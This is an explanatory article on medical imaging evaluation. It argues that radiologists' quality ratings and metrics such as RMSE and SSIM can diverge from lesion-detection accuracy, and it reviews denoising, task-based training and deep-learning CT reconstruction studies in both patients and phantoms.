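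Quality scores can correlate strongly with performance overall and still be a poor guide to the effect of a particular image defect. Burke and Snyder (1981) tested military images in *Quality Metrics Of Digitally Derived Imagery And Their Relation To Interpreter Performance* and found a correlation of 0.9 between judges' quality scores and how well interpreters extracted information. Noise significantly affected both. Blur significantly affected the quality scores, but its effect on interpretation was not significant (p = 0.146), so someone relying on the scores might have overpaid for a sharper system.

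### Clear preferences without a clear gain

Four years after reporting a correlation, Tingberg's group did not find one in a larger experiment, also on the lower spine (Tingberg, Båth and colleagues, 2004, *Comparison of two methods for evaluation of image quality of lumbar spine*). They varied the noise and sharpness of fifteen X-rays in seven combinations, which gave 105 images without lesions for visual grading. They then added artificial lesions in two arrangements to make another 210 images for a detection test.

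The detection test was a free-response forced error experiment. The reader marks suspicious places in order of confidence and stops at the first wrong mark, so the score depends on how many lesions the reader finds before making an error.

The nine experienced radiologists in the study preferred images with less noise, while sharpness had little effect on their grades. Neither noise nor sharpness affected how well they found the lesions, and their grades did not correlate with how well they found them.

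Tingberg and colleagues suggest that noise from the random arrival of photons may not limit the detection of lesions in the spine. Overlapping bone and soft tissue could hide a lesion just as well in a clean image as in a noisy one. If detection doesn't change with noise, grades can't correlate with it, which explains why the experiment found no correlation. A department that followed the radiologists' preferences would have kept the dose up. But in their journal article on the experiment, *Evaluation of image quality of lumbar spine images*, Tingberg, Båth and colleagues (2005) infer that hospitals might be able to lower the dose without losing important diagnostic information.

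Lee, Nishikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of agreement between radiologists*, found a similar split in breast CT. They chose four reconstructions, ranging from smooth with little noise to sharp with a lot of noise. Six radiologists with at least 15 years' experience rated how likely each of 50 lesions was to be malignant, and their ratings were checked against biopsy results. The average AUC was between 0.76 and 0.78 for every reconstruction, and the differences between reconstructions were not significant (p = 0.71).

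The same radiologists then saw all four versions of 30 of the lesions side by side and ranked the versions by how much diagnostic information they seemed to contain. As a group they favoured the second-smoothest, ranking it significantly above both the smoothest and the sharpest. In the table, A is the smoothest reconstruction and D is the sharpest.

| Radiologist | Favourite | AUC with favourite | Best reconstruction | AUC with best |
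|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | 0.74 | D | 0.81 |
| **2** | B | 0.78 | A | 0.81 |
| **3** | B and C (tied) | 0.70 and 0.74 | D | 0.76 |
| **4** | B | 0.84 | D | 0.88 |
| **5** | B | 0.77 | A | 0.86 |
| **6** | B | 0.71 | A | 0.80 |

Nobody performed best with the image settings they liked most. Lee and colleagues argue that this calls into question the usual practice of choosing settings based on radiologists' opinions.

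I think the table is weaker evidence against experts' ratings than it looks. No radiologist's AUC differed significantly between reconstructions, and the best of four noisy measurements will usually beat one picked in advance. If the reconstructions were equally good, all six radiologists would favour one other than their highest-scoring one more than one time in ten. The radiologists could also scroll through the whole breast when diagnosing but saw only the central slices when ranking. The study is better evidence that experts can agree on a favourite that makes no detectable difference to their accuracy than that they prefer worse images.

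Different radiologists may also need different images. Two did better with the sharpest reconstruction and two with the smoothest, and the difference between these pairs was statistically significant. If the difference is real, voting could lead to a compromise that suits few of the voters. But Lee and colleagues formed the pairs after seeing the results, and they warn against generalising from them.

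### The case for ratings

Ratings are much easier to collect than diagnoses. Investigators don't need patients with a confirmed disease, and they can grade many structures on the same images. Precht, Hansson and colleagues (2019), in *Radiographers' perspectives' on Visual Grading Analysis as a scientific method*, list low cost and detailed assessment among the method's advantages.

Ratings also detect small changes. Suppose a radiologist compares 100 pairs of images and prefers the same method in 67. With no real preference, the count would typically differ from 50 by only about 5, so one reader is enough to establish that the preference is real. Measuring a change in AUC to within about 0.02 took sixteen readers in the example from the section on reader studies.

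Tingberg and colleagues recommended visual grading for some optimisation studies because they considered it more robust and statistically more powerful than the detection test, even though the two had not correlated in their own experiment. But the extra power is for detecting changes in appearance. In their experiment, grading picked up a change in noise that had no measurable effect on finding lesions. Sensitivity to such harmless changes is useful for checking that a scanner's output hasn't drifted, but it may lead a hospital looking for the lowest safe dose to use more radiation than it needs.

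A better argument for visual grading is that detection tests are narrow. According to the 2005 article, their results hold only for the type of lesion in the experiment, while visual grading is more general. A detection test with one kind of artificial lesion could miss a loss of detail that would hide a fracture.

### When a rating is informative

Quality ratings are most informative about diagnosis when the property that changes the rating also limits the diagnosis. Noise makes faint liver lesions hard to find, so radiologists who complain about noise in a liver scan are probably noticing a problem that affects diagnosis. The same complaint about a spine X-ray may only be about its appearance. Asking about specific structures helps, because an overall rating can reflect whichever property stands out. In *Comparison of three reconstruction algorithms for low‐dose phase‐contrast computed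 tomography* (2025), seven radiologists rated scans of surgically removed breast tissue and favoured filtered back projection for its contrast, although another method did better on computed measures. Nobody measured diagnostic accuracy, so we don't know whether the radiologists' ratings or the computed measures would have predicted it better.

The correlation also depends on the range of image quality. If some images are too murky to read, ratings and accuracy will both be low for them, and the correlation will look strong. Hospitals usually choose between images that are all fairly good, and the evidence for a correlation among such images is much weaker.

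Finding no preference can be more reassuring than finding one. If radiologists compare two versions of the same diseased scans, look directly at the lesions and still show no preference, the versions probably support similar diagnoses. This inference fails if the scans contain no disease, or if the radiologists see only the processed version, because they then can't tell whether processing has removed a lesion.

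In most of the disagreements in these studies, radiologists disliked a change that did not measurably harm diagnosis. The studies provide less evidence about the more dangerous error, in which diagnosis gets worse but ratings do not fall. A hospital can guard against both errors by first running a small reader study at two or three settings. If ratings rank those settings in the same order as diagnostic performance, it can then use ratings to choose among the settings in between. It would have to repeat the check for a new algorithm or a different disease.

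## How can denoising improve an image's appearance and lose the lesion?

Denoising software replaces each pixel with an estimate based on the surrounding pixels and on assumptions about what tissue usually looks like, either written by hand or learned from other scans. Grain covers the whole image, so viewers notice immediately when it is removed. A faint lesion may cover only a few dozen pixels, and if the software smooths it away too, the image still looks clean. Denoising can therefore make diagnosis worse without lowering ratings, which is the more dangerous error.

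### Why processing cannot add information

Anyone who has the noisy image can run the denoising software and then decide from its output. Every strategy that works on the denoised image is therefore also available to an observer of the noisy one, and the best strategy for the noisy image must be at least as good. It follows that denoising can't raise the ideal observer's AUC. Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. If $Y$ is the truth about the lesion, $g$ the noisy image and $h(g)$ the denoised image,

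$$I(Y; h(g)) \le I(Y; g)$$

where $I$ measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Doubling every pixel value loses nothing, because anyone could reverse it. Software that turns two different noisy images into the same clean one loses whatever distinguished them, which matters if one was more likely to contain a lesion.

Processing an image can still help human readers detect a lesion. In the earlier two-pixel example, suppose software subtracted 80% of the second pixel from the first before displaying the image. For the small lesion, the signal-to-noise ratio of an observer who couldn't undo correlated noise would then rise from 1.00 to 1.67, while the ideal observer's would stay at 1.67.

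### The contrast falls too

For an observer who judges a suspicious spot by its brightness, $d'$ is the lesion's contrast divided by the noise in that brightness. Smoothing lowers both, so it raises $d'$ only if the noise falls by a larger proportion than the contrast. For example, two denoisers might each halve the noise in a scan where the lesion differs from its surroundings by 10 HU.

| Image | Contrast (HU) | Noise (HU) | $d'$ | AUC |
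|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| **Denoiser A** | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| **Denoiser B** | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

Both denoisers make healthy tissue look equally clean, but A makes the lesion harder to find and B makes it easier.

Denoiser A makes the lesion harder to detect but lowers the RMSE, even inside the lesion. Measured against a noise-free reference, the original image has an error of 10 HU there. Denoiser A's output has 5 HU of noise and is 6 HU too faint, so its error is $\sqrt{5^2 + 6^2}$, or about 7.8 HU.

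### Why squared error favours the average

Developers often train denoising networks to minimise mean squared error (MSE), the square of RMSE. Suppose a noisy patch leaves a probability $p$ that it contains a lesion 10 HU darker than its surroundings. If the network darkens the patch by $x$, its expected squared error is

$$p(10 - x)^2 + (1 - p)x^2$$

which is smallest when $x = 10p$. With a 30% chance of a lesion, showing the lesion at full strength costs 70 on average and erasing it costs 30. Showing a 3 HU shadow costs only 21, so training favours the shadow.

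$p$ is smaller when lesions are faint or rare. If one patch in 100 contains a lesion, and a particular patch is ten times as probable with a lesion as without one, $p$ is only 9%, so the network should darken that patch by 0.9 HU.

That shadow is darker where a lesion is more likely, so an observer with perfect eyesight could still use it to rank patches, but a radiologist may not see a difference of 0.9 HU. Real networks also only approximate the best output, and training them to minimize MSE does little to make them accurate on small lesions, which barely affect the total error.

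### A virtual trial of heart scans

In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) tested a common type of denoising network on simulated myocardial perfusion SPECT scans of the heart. For a real scan, doctors inject a radioactive tracer that heart muscle takes up from the blood. A camera records the gamma rays the tracer emits, and a region with poor blood flow appears as a dark patch, called a perfusion defect.

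The trial had 4,800 simulated patients, half male and half female, with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake. Yu and colleagues divided them into four equal groups and gave half of each group a defect. Each group had a different type of defect, with one of two combinations of size and contrast, in either the front or the lower wall of the heart. The researchers then simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it. At such low doses, noise limits detection more than differences in anatomy do, so a good denoiser could help a lot.

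They trained a separate network for each of the 16 combinations of defect type and low-dose level, using MSE and 200 pairs of low-dose and normal-dose images. They tested each network on another 400 pairs of images with and without defects. To read the images, they used a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO), which other researchers had checked against people on this task at about a tenth of the normal counts.

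Denoising significantly improved RMSE and SSIM for every defect type at every dose. It did not significantly change the AUC for any defect type, and the ROC curves before and after denoising almost overlapped. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that denoising often degraded detection, and the CHO's calculated signal-to-noise ratio did fall for each defect type. But since no change in AUC was significant, the trial is stronger evidence that denoising failed to help than that it did harm.

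In some images, the network removed a defect that was visible in both the low-dose and the normal-dose scan, and in others it created a defect in a healthy heart. At first glance, these denoised images looked less noisy than the low-dose scans and more like the normal-dose ones.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues split the Hotelling formula into separate directions of variation among the channel outputs:

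$$\text{SNR}^2 = \sum_m \frac{\alpha_m^2}{\lambda_m}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is how far a defect shifts the average output in direction $m$, and $\lambda_m$ is the variance in that direction. The worked example above has a single direction, in which denoiser A lowers $10^2/10^2 = 1$ to $4^2/5^2 = 0.64$, the square of 0.8. In the heart scans, denoising likewise reduced the variances, which by itself would have helped, but it also shrank the average difference between hearts with and without a defect enough to outweigh that gain.

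The trial tested only one kind of network on simulated patients, and Yu and colleagues draw no conclusion about deep-learning denoising in general. Two hundred training pairs is also rather few, but a simpler simulation makes it less likely that a shortage of training data is the whole explanation. In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022) trained a network on 4,000 pairs of two-dimensional images with random lumpy backgrounds and circular signals.

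| | RMSE | SSIM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before denoising** | 0.056 | 0.40 | 0.805 |
| **After denoising** | 0.030 | 0.77 | 0.665 |

This time AUC fell by far more than chance would explain. By the formula from the section on detection, the fall corresponds to $d'$ dropping by about half, from 1.2 to 0.6. Yu, Rahman and Jha tested 20 kinds of signal (five sizes at four contrasts), and denoising didn't improve detection of any of them. At the highest contrast, detection suffered less for larger signals, which suggests that the network was acting much like a blurring filter.

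### Deeper networks, lower error, less information

Larger networks might solve the problem if its only cause were that the networks were too crude. In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) varied the number of layers from 3 to 13. They trained each network on 20,000 simulated nuclear-medicine images containing a faint blob at a known position. For networks trained on MSE, RMSE fell from 75.4 in the noisy images to 13.1 with three layers and 11.5 with thirteen. SSIM rose from 0.37 to 0.94 with three layers and 0.95 with thirteen.

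All five mathematical observers in this comparison did worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones. For the near-ideal observer and two versions of the Hotelling observer, performance fell further as the denoising network got deeper. The same happened when networks were trained on a "perceptual" loss instead of MSE. This loss is meant to be closer to human vision, and it compares features that another network learned from ordinary photographs.

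The CHO and the non-prewhitening observer also lost some performance, but network depth made little difference to them. The deeper networks mainly damaged the statistical relations between pixels, which these two observers use little or not at all. People may not use these relations much either, so the added harm from depth could affect detection software more than radiologists.

Li and colleagues also traced where the information was lost, using simpler networks with only linear steps. A Hotelling observer had an AUC of 0.638 on the noisy images. In a 15-layer network, its AUC stayed at 0.638 through the intermediate layers, then fell to 0.616 at the output. The last layer combines 32 versions of the image into one, which irreversibly discards some information useful for finding the blob. A three-layer network caused no measurable drop in AUC.

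Two other results fit the mechanism. Denoising reduced the detection of small blobs more than large ones, and detection of the largest did not fall significantly as the denoising network got deeper. The researchers attribute this to MSE giving every pixel equal weight. Denoising improved detection in one case, when a shallow denoising network processed images for a weak observer that was also a shallow neural network. The benefit disappeared when either network was deeper.

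### Higher scores at a quarter of the dose

*Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer* (Kc and Zeng, 2024) compared eight CT denoisers at the US Food and Drug Administration. Five were neural networks trained on scans from six patients, and three were conventional filters. On quarter-dose scans of a seventh patient, six of the eight raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 decibels, equivalent to cutting RMSE by roughly 24% to 35%. The other two, both neural networks, lowered PSNR slightly. RED-CNN, the network whose output readers had rated higher for the visibility of faint lesions in an earlier test, produced the largest gain.

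For the detection test, Kc and Zeng simulated scans of a phantom containing four faint discs, from 3 mm wide with a contrast of 14 HU to 10 mm wide with a contrast of 3 HU. A CHO found the discs about as well in quarter-dose images with denoising as without it, but less well than in normal-dose images. Some denoisers improved detection slightly, and others made it worse. A hospital that cut the dose by three quarters because of the PSNR gain would have made such discs harder to find.

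The comparison is imperfect because the PSNR figures come from a patient and the detection figures from a uniform phantom. Networks trained on patient images might do worse on a phantom, which looks unlike anything in their training data.

*One Step Is Optimal* (2026) avoids that problem by inserting lesions into low-dose CT images. Its 27 training runs combine three network designs, three methods of supervision and three random starting points. In all 27, denoising lowered the detectability of lesions with a contrast of 160 HU, as measured by a CHO, although PSNR and SSIM rose overall. These lesions were already easy to detect at the dose tested, which left little room for improvement, so the result mainly shows that denoising can weaken an easily detected signal. The networks showed no sign of adding false lesions at the tested locations.

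Neural networks can improve task performance too. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) tested a network that reconstructs images from MRI scans sped up 4.9 times. A second neural network acted as the observer and had to tell a single object from two close together. The reconstruction network clearly improved performance over a simple conventional reconstruction when the objects were 4 or 5 mm long, but made little difference at 6 to 8 mm. Its images also had markedly higher PSNR and SSIM, but neither metric reflected how the benefit depended on object size.

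### Training with a task term

If a network loses lesions because its training objective barely counts them, the obvious remedy is to count them. Li, Li and Anastasio (2022), in *On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising*, first trained a network on MSE in the usual way. They then attached a one-layer observer network that had to say from the denoised image whether a lesion was present, and retrained the last few layers of the denoiser together with this observer. The combined loss was

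$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ penalises the observer's mistakes. A smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on detection.

The images were patches of real lung CT scans, with real or inserted nodules and simulated low-dose noise. When nodules could appear anywhere in the lung, the observer did little better than guessing on the ordinary denoiser's images, with an AUC of 0.58 for a 9-layer network and 0.55 for a 15-layer one. Adding the task term raised the AUC, and giving it more weight raised it further. With nodules at a fixed position, the task term also improved the performance of mathematical observers that weren't used in training.

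The loss of fidelity depended on $\lambda$. With three layers retrained, RMSE rose only from 1.34 to 1.36 at $\lambda = 0.3$, where most of the weight was already on the task and detection had improved greatly. At $\lambda = 0.01$, RMSE rose to 2.11 and the images were visibly blurred. A reader would probably have rated those images lower, although the observer found more nodules in them.

In *DEMIST*, Rahman, Yu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to heart SPECT and tested it on scans of real patients. Their task term penalises the network for changing the channel outputs at the site of the defect, rather than for getting a yes-or-no decision wrong. Those outputs matter because a CHO, and perhaps a person, would use them to find the defect. They took normal scans from 338 patients, inserted artificial defects into some, and simulated lower doses by randomly discarding recorded gamma rays.

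| Dose | RMSE, no denoising | RMSE, MSE only | RMSE, with task term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6.25%** | 6.87 | 5.00 | 5.58 |
| **12.5%** | 4.81 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| **25%** | 3.16 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

At all three doses, the network with the task term gave a significantly higher AUC than both the untouched images and the same network trained on MSE alone. The MSE-only network generally did not improve on the untouched images, so the result of the virtual trial also held with real anatomy. RMSE could not have identified the better network, because the two had nearly equal RMSE at the higher doses and the MSE-only network had the better RMSE at the lowest. Rahman and colleagues repeated the calculation from the virtual trial and found that both networks reduced the noise, but only the one with the task term preserved the difference between hearts with and without a defect.

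Detection remained worse than at normal dose. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the CHO relied on the same kind of features that the training had protected. A second mathematical observer gave similar results, but it also used channels, and no human readers took part.

Other researchers have applied the same principle. *A detection-task-specific deep-learning method* uses a similar term to process heart scans taken from fewer angles, and reports a significantly higher AUC than for unprocessed scans. *Task-based Regularization in Penalized Least-Squares for Binary Signal Detection Tasks* (2025) adds a task term to a conventional denoising method.

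### When the task changes

A network trained to preserve one kind of lesion may not preserve another. Li, Li and Anastasio measured this "task shift" by training with nodules always at the centre of the patch and testing with nodules at random positions, then doing the reverse. Both shifts made detection worse, but the drop was much larger for the network trained on central nodules, because its training had never required it to preserve a nodule anywhere else. The harm was greatest when the task term had the most weight, and shrank as the relative weight of MSE increased. The researchers suggest training on the harder, more varied task.

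The heart study included a milder shift. The network was trained on defects spanning 30° or 60° of the heart wall, and the test added 45° defects. The network still improved detection of these, but 45° lies between the two training sizes, and every defect was in the front or lower wall. The CHO was also given each defect's location, so the test could not show whether the network had created false defects elsewhere in the heart.

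## Does deep-learning CT reconstruction help radiologists find lesions?

Most of those denoising experiments used mathematical observers to read the images. Radiologists have since tested commercial deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) on patient scans, mostly by looking for liver metastases, which are tumours that have spread from another organ. These are a demanding test because they are often small and only slightly darker than the liver around them.

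A hospital that buys DLR can keep its radiation dose and hope to find more lesions, or lower the dose and hope to find as many as before. The dispute is mainly about lowering the dose. People had the same hope for iterative reconstruction a decade earlier. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, found that even a modest dose cut made radiologists worse at assessing metastases, and that iterative reconstruction didn't make up for the lower dose.

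### Better-rated images, fewer small lesions

Corey Jensen's group then tested DLR in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022). They scanned 51 patients with colorectal cancer twice in the same breath hold, once at the standard dose and once at a dose 65% lower. They reconstructed the standard-dose scans with filtered back projection (FBP) and the low-dose scans with DLR. Three radiologists rated the images and looked for lesions, of which there were 161.

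The radiologists rated the low-dose images made with deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) significantly higher than the standard-dose images. The low-dose images also had a higher contrast-to-noise ratio for the metastases (their difference from normal liver, divided by the noise), at 3.9 against 3.5. But of the 65 lesions no larger than 5 mm, the radiologists found 63 at the standard dose and 47 at the low dose. Detection of larger lesions did not differ. Accuracy in classifying all 161 lesions fell from 80% at the standard dose to 67% at the low dose.

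The radiologists were also less confident about individual lesions at the low dose, even though they thought the images were better. A hospital that asked about confidence in particular findings would have had a warning that it couldn't get from the overall quality ratings.

The trade publication Radiology Business reported these results as a success in an article titled *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%*, but Jensen warned in the same article that CT quickly becomes inadequate for small, faint liver lesions as the dose falls.

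The experiment can't show what caused the loss, because the dose and the algorithm changed together. The lower dose may have hidden the lesions, some of which DLR then recovered, or DLR may have smoothed some away. Separating these effects requires testing both algorithms at both doses.

### Separating the dose from the software

Tormund Njølstad's team in Norway tested this in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 patients at three doses and reconstructed every scan with both a hybrid iterative method and high-strength deep-learning reconstruction. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, read the scans in random order without knowing the dose or the algorithm. A lesion counted as found if either radiologist marked it with at least intermediate confidence. There were 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, 233 of them no larger than 10 mm.

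| Average dose (mGy) | Liver noise, iterative (HU) | Liver noise, DLR (HU) | Lesions up to 10 mm found, iterative | Lesions up to 10 mm found, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **14.2** | 11.2 | 7.0 | 185 (79.4%) | 184 (79.0%) |
| **7.8** | 13.5 | 8.1 | 130 (55.8%) | 128 (54.9%) |
| **5.1** | 15.4 | 8.8 | 102 (43.8%) | 105 (45.1%) |

Deep-learning reconstruction cut the noise by 40% on average and raised the contrast-to-noise ratio between liver and muscle by 67%. At each dose, the radiologists found practically the same number of lesions with either algorithm. The number of false alarms was also similar.

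The lowest-dose DLR images had less noise than the standard-dose iterative images (8.8 HU against 11.2), but radiologists found 80 fewer small lesions in them. Choosing the dose by noise alone would therefore have been a serious mistake. Detection of lesions larger than 10 mm fell much less, from 90% with the iterative method at the standard dose to 86% and 87% with DLR at the two lower doses, and neither drop was significant.

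The results don't rule out a modest benefit from DLR at a fixed dose. Njølstad's team estimated that DLR multiplied the odds of finding a lesion by 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.49. If a lesion had a 50% chance of being found on the iterative images, that interval would put its chance with DLR between 45% and 60%.

The evidence about dose has two weaknesses. First, the standard-dose scan always came first, and the injected contrast agent, which brightens normal liver more than metastases, was fading. The liver was 6 HU darker by the medium-dose scan, so some of the fall from 79% to 55% may be due to timing. Timing can't explain the further fall to 45%, because the team varied the order of the two reduced-dose scans and the liver's brightness differed by only 0.7 HU between them. Second, the radiologist who set the reference standard used the standard-dose scans along with the patients'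 earlier and later imaging, which may have favoured lesions visible at the standard dose. Neither weakness affects the comparison between algorithms.

The Norwegian team measured noise but did not ask the radiologists which images they preferred. Their study is therefore weaker evidence than Jensen's that ratings can rise while detection falls, but it is better evidence about the cause.

### Patients in whom DLR helped

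In *Low-dose liver CT* (Caruso, De Santis and colleagues, 2023), quality ratings and lesion detection agreed. The study compared several reconstructions of the same scans from 50 cancer patients, so the dose was identical. Two radiologists gave medium-strength DLR the highest quality score, a median of 5 out of 5. High-strength DLR had the least noise but scored only 4, so the radiologists weren't simply choosing the least noisy image. With medium-strength DLR, they found 32 of the 33 lesions no larger than 5 mm, compared with 26 using the usual iterative method. However, 105 of the 130 lesions of all sizes were benign, so the study provides little evidence about small metastases.

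The largest of these patient studies, *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024), had mixed results. Two readers counted metastases in 121 patients, up to ten per patient.

| Reader | Iterative | DLR, low | DLR, medium | DLR, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three years' training** | 673 | 679 | 680 | 686 |
| **Ten years' experience** | 686 | 674 | 674 | 733 |

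Only the experienced reader found significantly more lesions, and only with high-strength DLR. Both readers' quality ratings rose with every step from iterative to high-strength DLR, but the experienced reader's lesion count didn't rise until the last step. Both readers rated low-strength DLR above the iterative images, although its measured noise was slightly higher.

Every patient had metastases, and Kanan and colleagues verified few of the counts, so some of the 47 extra marks could be false alarms. They checked the patients in whom both readers counted more metastases with one method than with the other. A third radiologist confirmed that high-strength DLR showed more metastases in ten patients and the iterative method showed more in one. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The lesions the readers missed on the iterative images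 had a median size of 7 mm, and the one they missed with DLR was 11 mm.

The best patient evidence for a lower dose comes from Shanghai. In *Image quality, diagnostic performance of reduced-dose abdominal CT*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that combines a neural network with full iterative reconstruction. They scanned 56 patients, who had a total of 422 liver lesions, at both 9.5 and 4.8 mGy in one breath hold.

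| Images | Quality score (of 5) | Lesions up to 10 mm found | AUC for metastases, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half dose, hybrid iterative** | 3.5 | 62% | 0.78 |
| **Standard dose, hybrid iterative** | 4.2 | 70% | 0.86 |
| **Half dose, neural network** | 4.5 | 72% | 0.86 |

Radiologists found fewer lesions when the dose was halved, but neural-network reconstruction restored the detection rate. Quality scores and detection rates ranked the three sets of images in the same order. However, the half-dose neural-network images scored significantly higher for quality than the standard-dose images, although their detection rate was not significantly higher.

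*Ultra-low-dose hepatic computed tomography* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger dose cut, of 73%, in 65 patients. Radiologists rated the low-dose images made with deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) about the same as standard-dose iterative ones, but found only 42 of the 54 lesions smaller than 5 mm. At the standard dose they missed three of all 147 lesions, so they found at least 51 of the small ones. They therefore found at least nine fewer small lesions in the low-dose DLR images, despite the similar ratings. DLR was still clearly better than iterative reconstruction at the same low dose. The radiologists judged those iterative images unfit for diagnosis and found only 31 of the small lesions in them.

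In both of these studies, one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing with Dual-Energy CT* describes a third reduced-dose comparison, with 80 patients. The researchers combined DLR with dual-energy CT, which uses two X-ray energies to distinguish materials better. At 45% less radiation, radiologists found 98% or 96% of lesions, depending on how the software displayed the data, compared with 97% on conventional standard-dose scans. Because nearly every lesion was visible in every version, the test was unlikely to reveal a difference. The researchers also changed the scanning technique along with the algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DLR.

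Researchers have tried far lower doses for lung nodules, which stay visible in noisier images. *AI reconstruction aids lung nodule detection on ultralow-dose CT* (Ridley, 2022) describes a study of 203 patients by researchers in Shanghai, who used about the dose of a single chest X-ray. Nodule-finding software detected 808 of 1,066 nodules with DLR and 781 with iterative reconstruction. DLR also made the nodules' measured diameters more accurate. One radiologist operated the software and another checked the findings, so the gain may not be the same for a radiologist reading unaided.

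Other comparisons found no benefit in detection. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* (2025), all three readers rated DLR higher on scans for blood clots in deep veins, but their AUCs did not change significantly. One reader's AUC rose from 0.77 with hybrid iterative reconstruction to 0.80 with DLR, and another's fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Njølstad's team also cite a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, which found no difference in detection between iterative reconstruction and any strength of DLR for 25 liver lesions of up to 10 mm.

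Slice thickness might explain some of the disagreement about DLR at a fixed dose. Caruso, Kanan, Qiu and Hou used slices of 1 to 1.25 mm, which are noisier than the 2.5 mm slices in the Norwegian study, so DLR had more noise to remove. But the Norwegian low-dose iterative images were about as noisy as Kanan's (15 and 16 HU, both measured in muscle), and DLR still didn't help. The methods Qiu and Hou tested also repeatedly compare the image with the scanner's raw readings, which might protect faint lesions. Nobody has tested either explanation directly.

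### What phantoms predict

Phantom studies are more favourable to DLR. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction*, Njølstad and colleagues (2022) scanned an artificial abdomen, with faint lesions in its liver, at five radiation doses. Ten radiologists, eight physicists and two radiographers each made 600 forced choices between an image with lesions and one without. They chose correctly more often with high-strength DLR than with iterative reconstruction, by 10 percentage points at 10 mGy and 5 points at 5 mGy. The difference was not significant at 20 and 25 mGy.

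To turn these scores into a possible dose saving, they fitted a curve for each algorithm. If $D$ is the proportion of correct choices at dose $x$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants chosen to fit the data,

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \text{erf}\!\left(\alpha x^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The error function, erf, makes $D$ rise from 0.5 (guessing) at zero dose towards 1 at high doses. To reach the same score, DLR needed 42% less dose than iterative reconstruction and 55% less than FBP.

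We can also write the curve in terms of the detectability index, $d'$. The forced-choice score equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, so the formula gives $d' = 2\alpha x^{\beta}$. If only photon noise limits detection, $d'$ rises with the square root of the dose, so $\beta$ is one half. A dose saving of 42% would then mean that DLR multiplied $d'$ by $1/\sqrt{0.58}$, an increase of about 31%, at any given dose.

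*Detectability of Small Low-Attenuation Lesions With Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction* (2023) reports a still larger dose reduction. With 24 readers and a uniform phantom, high-strength DLR was non-inferior to the older methods with 90% less radiation. Results from a mathematical observer supported a reduction of only 70%. Medium-strength DLR passed the non-inferiority test at a 90% reduction but failed it at 70%, which makes no physical sense and suggests that the test was rather imprecise.

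Greffier, Liogier and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning image reconstruction algorithms for CT*, measured a phantom on four manufacturers' scanners. DLR gave a higher calculated $d'$ than iterative reconstruction on all four, by 34% on one scanner and by up to 547% on another. By the square-root rule, these gains would allow dose cuts of 44% and 98%. No human readers took part, and a calculation like this is not enough to justify a hospital cutting its dose by 98%.

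### Why phantoms and patients disagree

Njølstad's phantom and patient studies are closely comparable because both used the same manufacturer's scanner range and the same two algorithms at the same settings. With a 42% dose reduction, DLR at 8.2 mGy should match iterative reconstruction at 14.2 mGy. In patients, the radiologists found 128 small lesions with DLR at an average of 7.8 mGy, compared with 185 with iterative reconstruction at 14.2 mGy. The fading contrast agent may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

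The phantom readers saw two small cropped images and knew that one contained lesions. The radiologists, however, had to search a whole liver, where blood vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat can look like tumours.

Anatomy also limits how much denoising can help. If the evidence for a lesion of contrast $C$ varies because of both noise ($\sigma_n$) and anatomy ($\sigma_a$), then

$$d' = \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2}}$$

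A uniform phantom has no anatomical variation ($\sigma_a = 0$), so halving the noise without altering the lesion doubles the detectability index $d'$. If anatomy adds as much variation as the original noise, the same reduction raises $d'$ by only 26%.

Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested deep-learning reconstruction (DLR) with a realistic background in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*. They printed nine phantoms from one patient's neck scan and put a faint 1 cm lesion in eight of them. Thirteen radiologists each read 936 images. The AUC was 0.72 with DLR, 0.70 with iterative reconstruction and 0.67 with filtered back projection (FBP). DLR also did best when the radiologists had to mark the lesion's position.

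The dose had surprisingly little effect on detection. Under the square-root rule, $d'$ should more than triple between 0.5 and 5.2 mGy. With FBP, $d'$ rose by about 70% (the AUC went from 0.62 to 0.70), and with DLR the AUC was 0.73 at the lowest dose and 0.72 at the highest. Bellmann and colleagues conclude that DLR permits doses as low as 0.5 mGy if doctors accept uncertainty about smaller features. However, they tested only one size of lesion in one person's anatomy, which the radiologists saw repeatedly.

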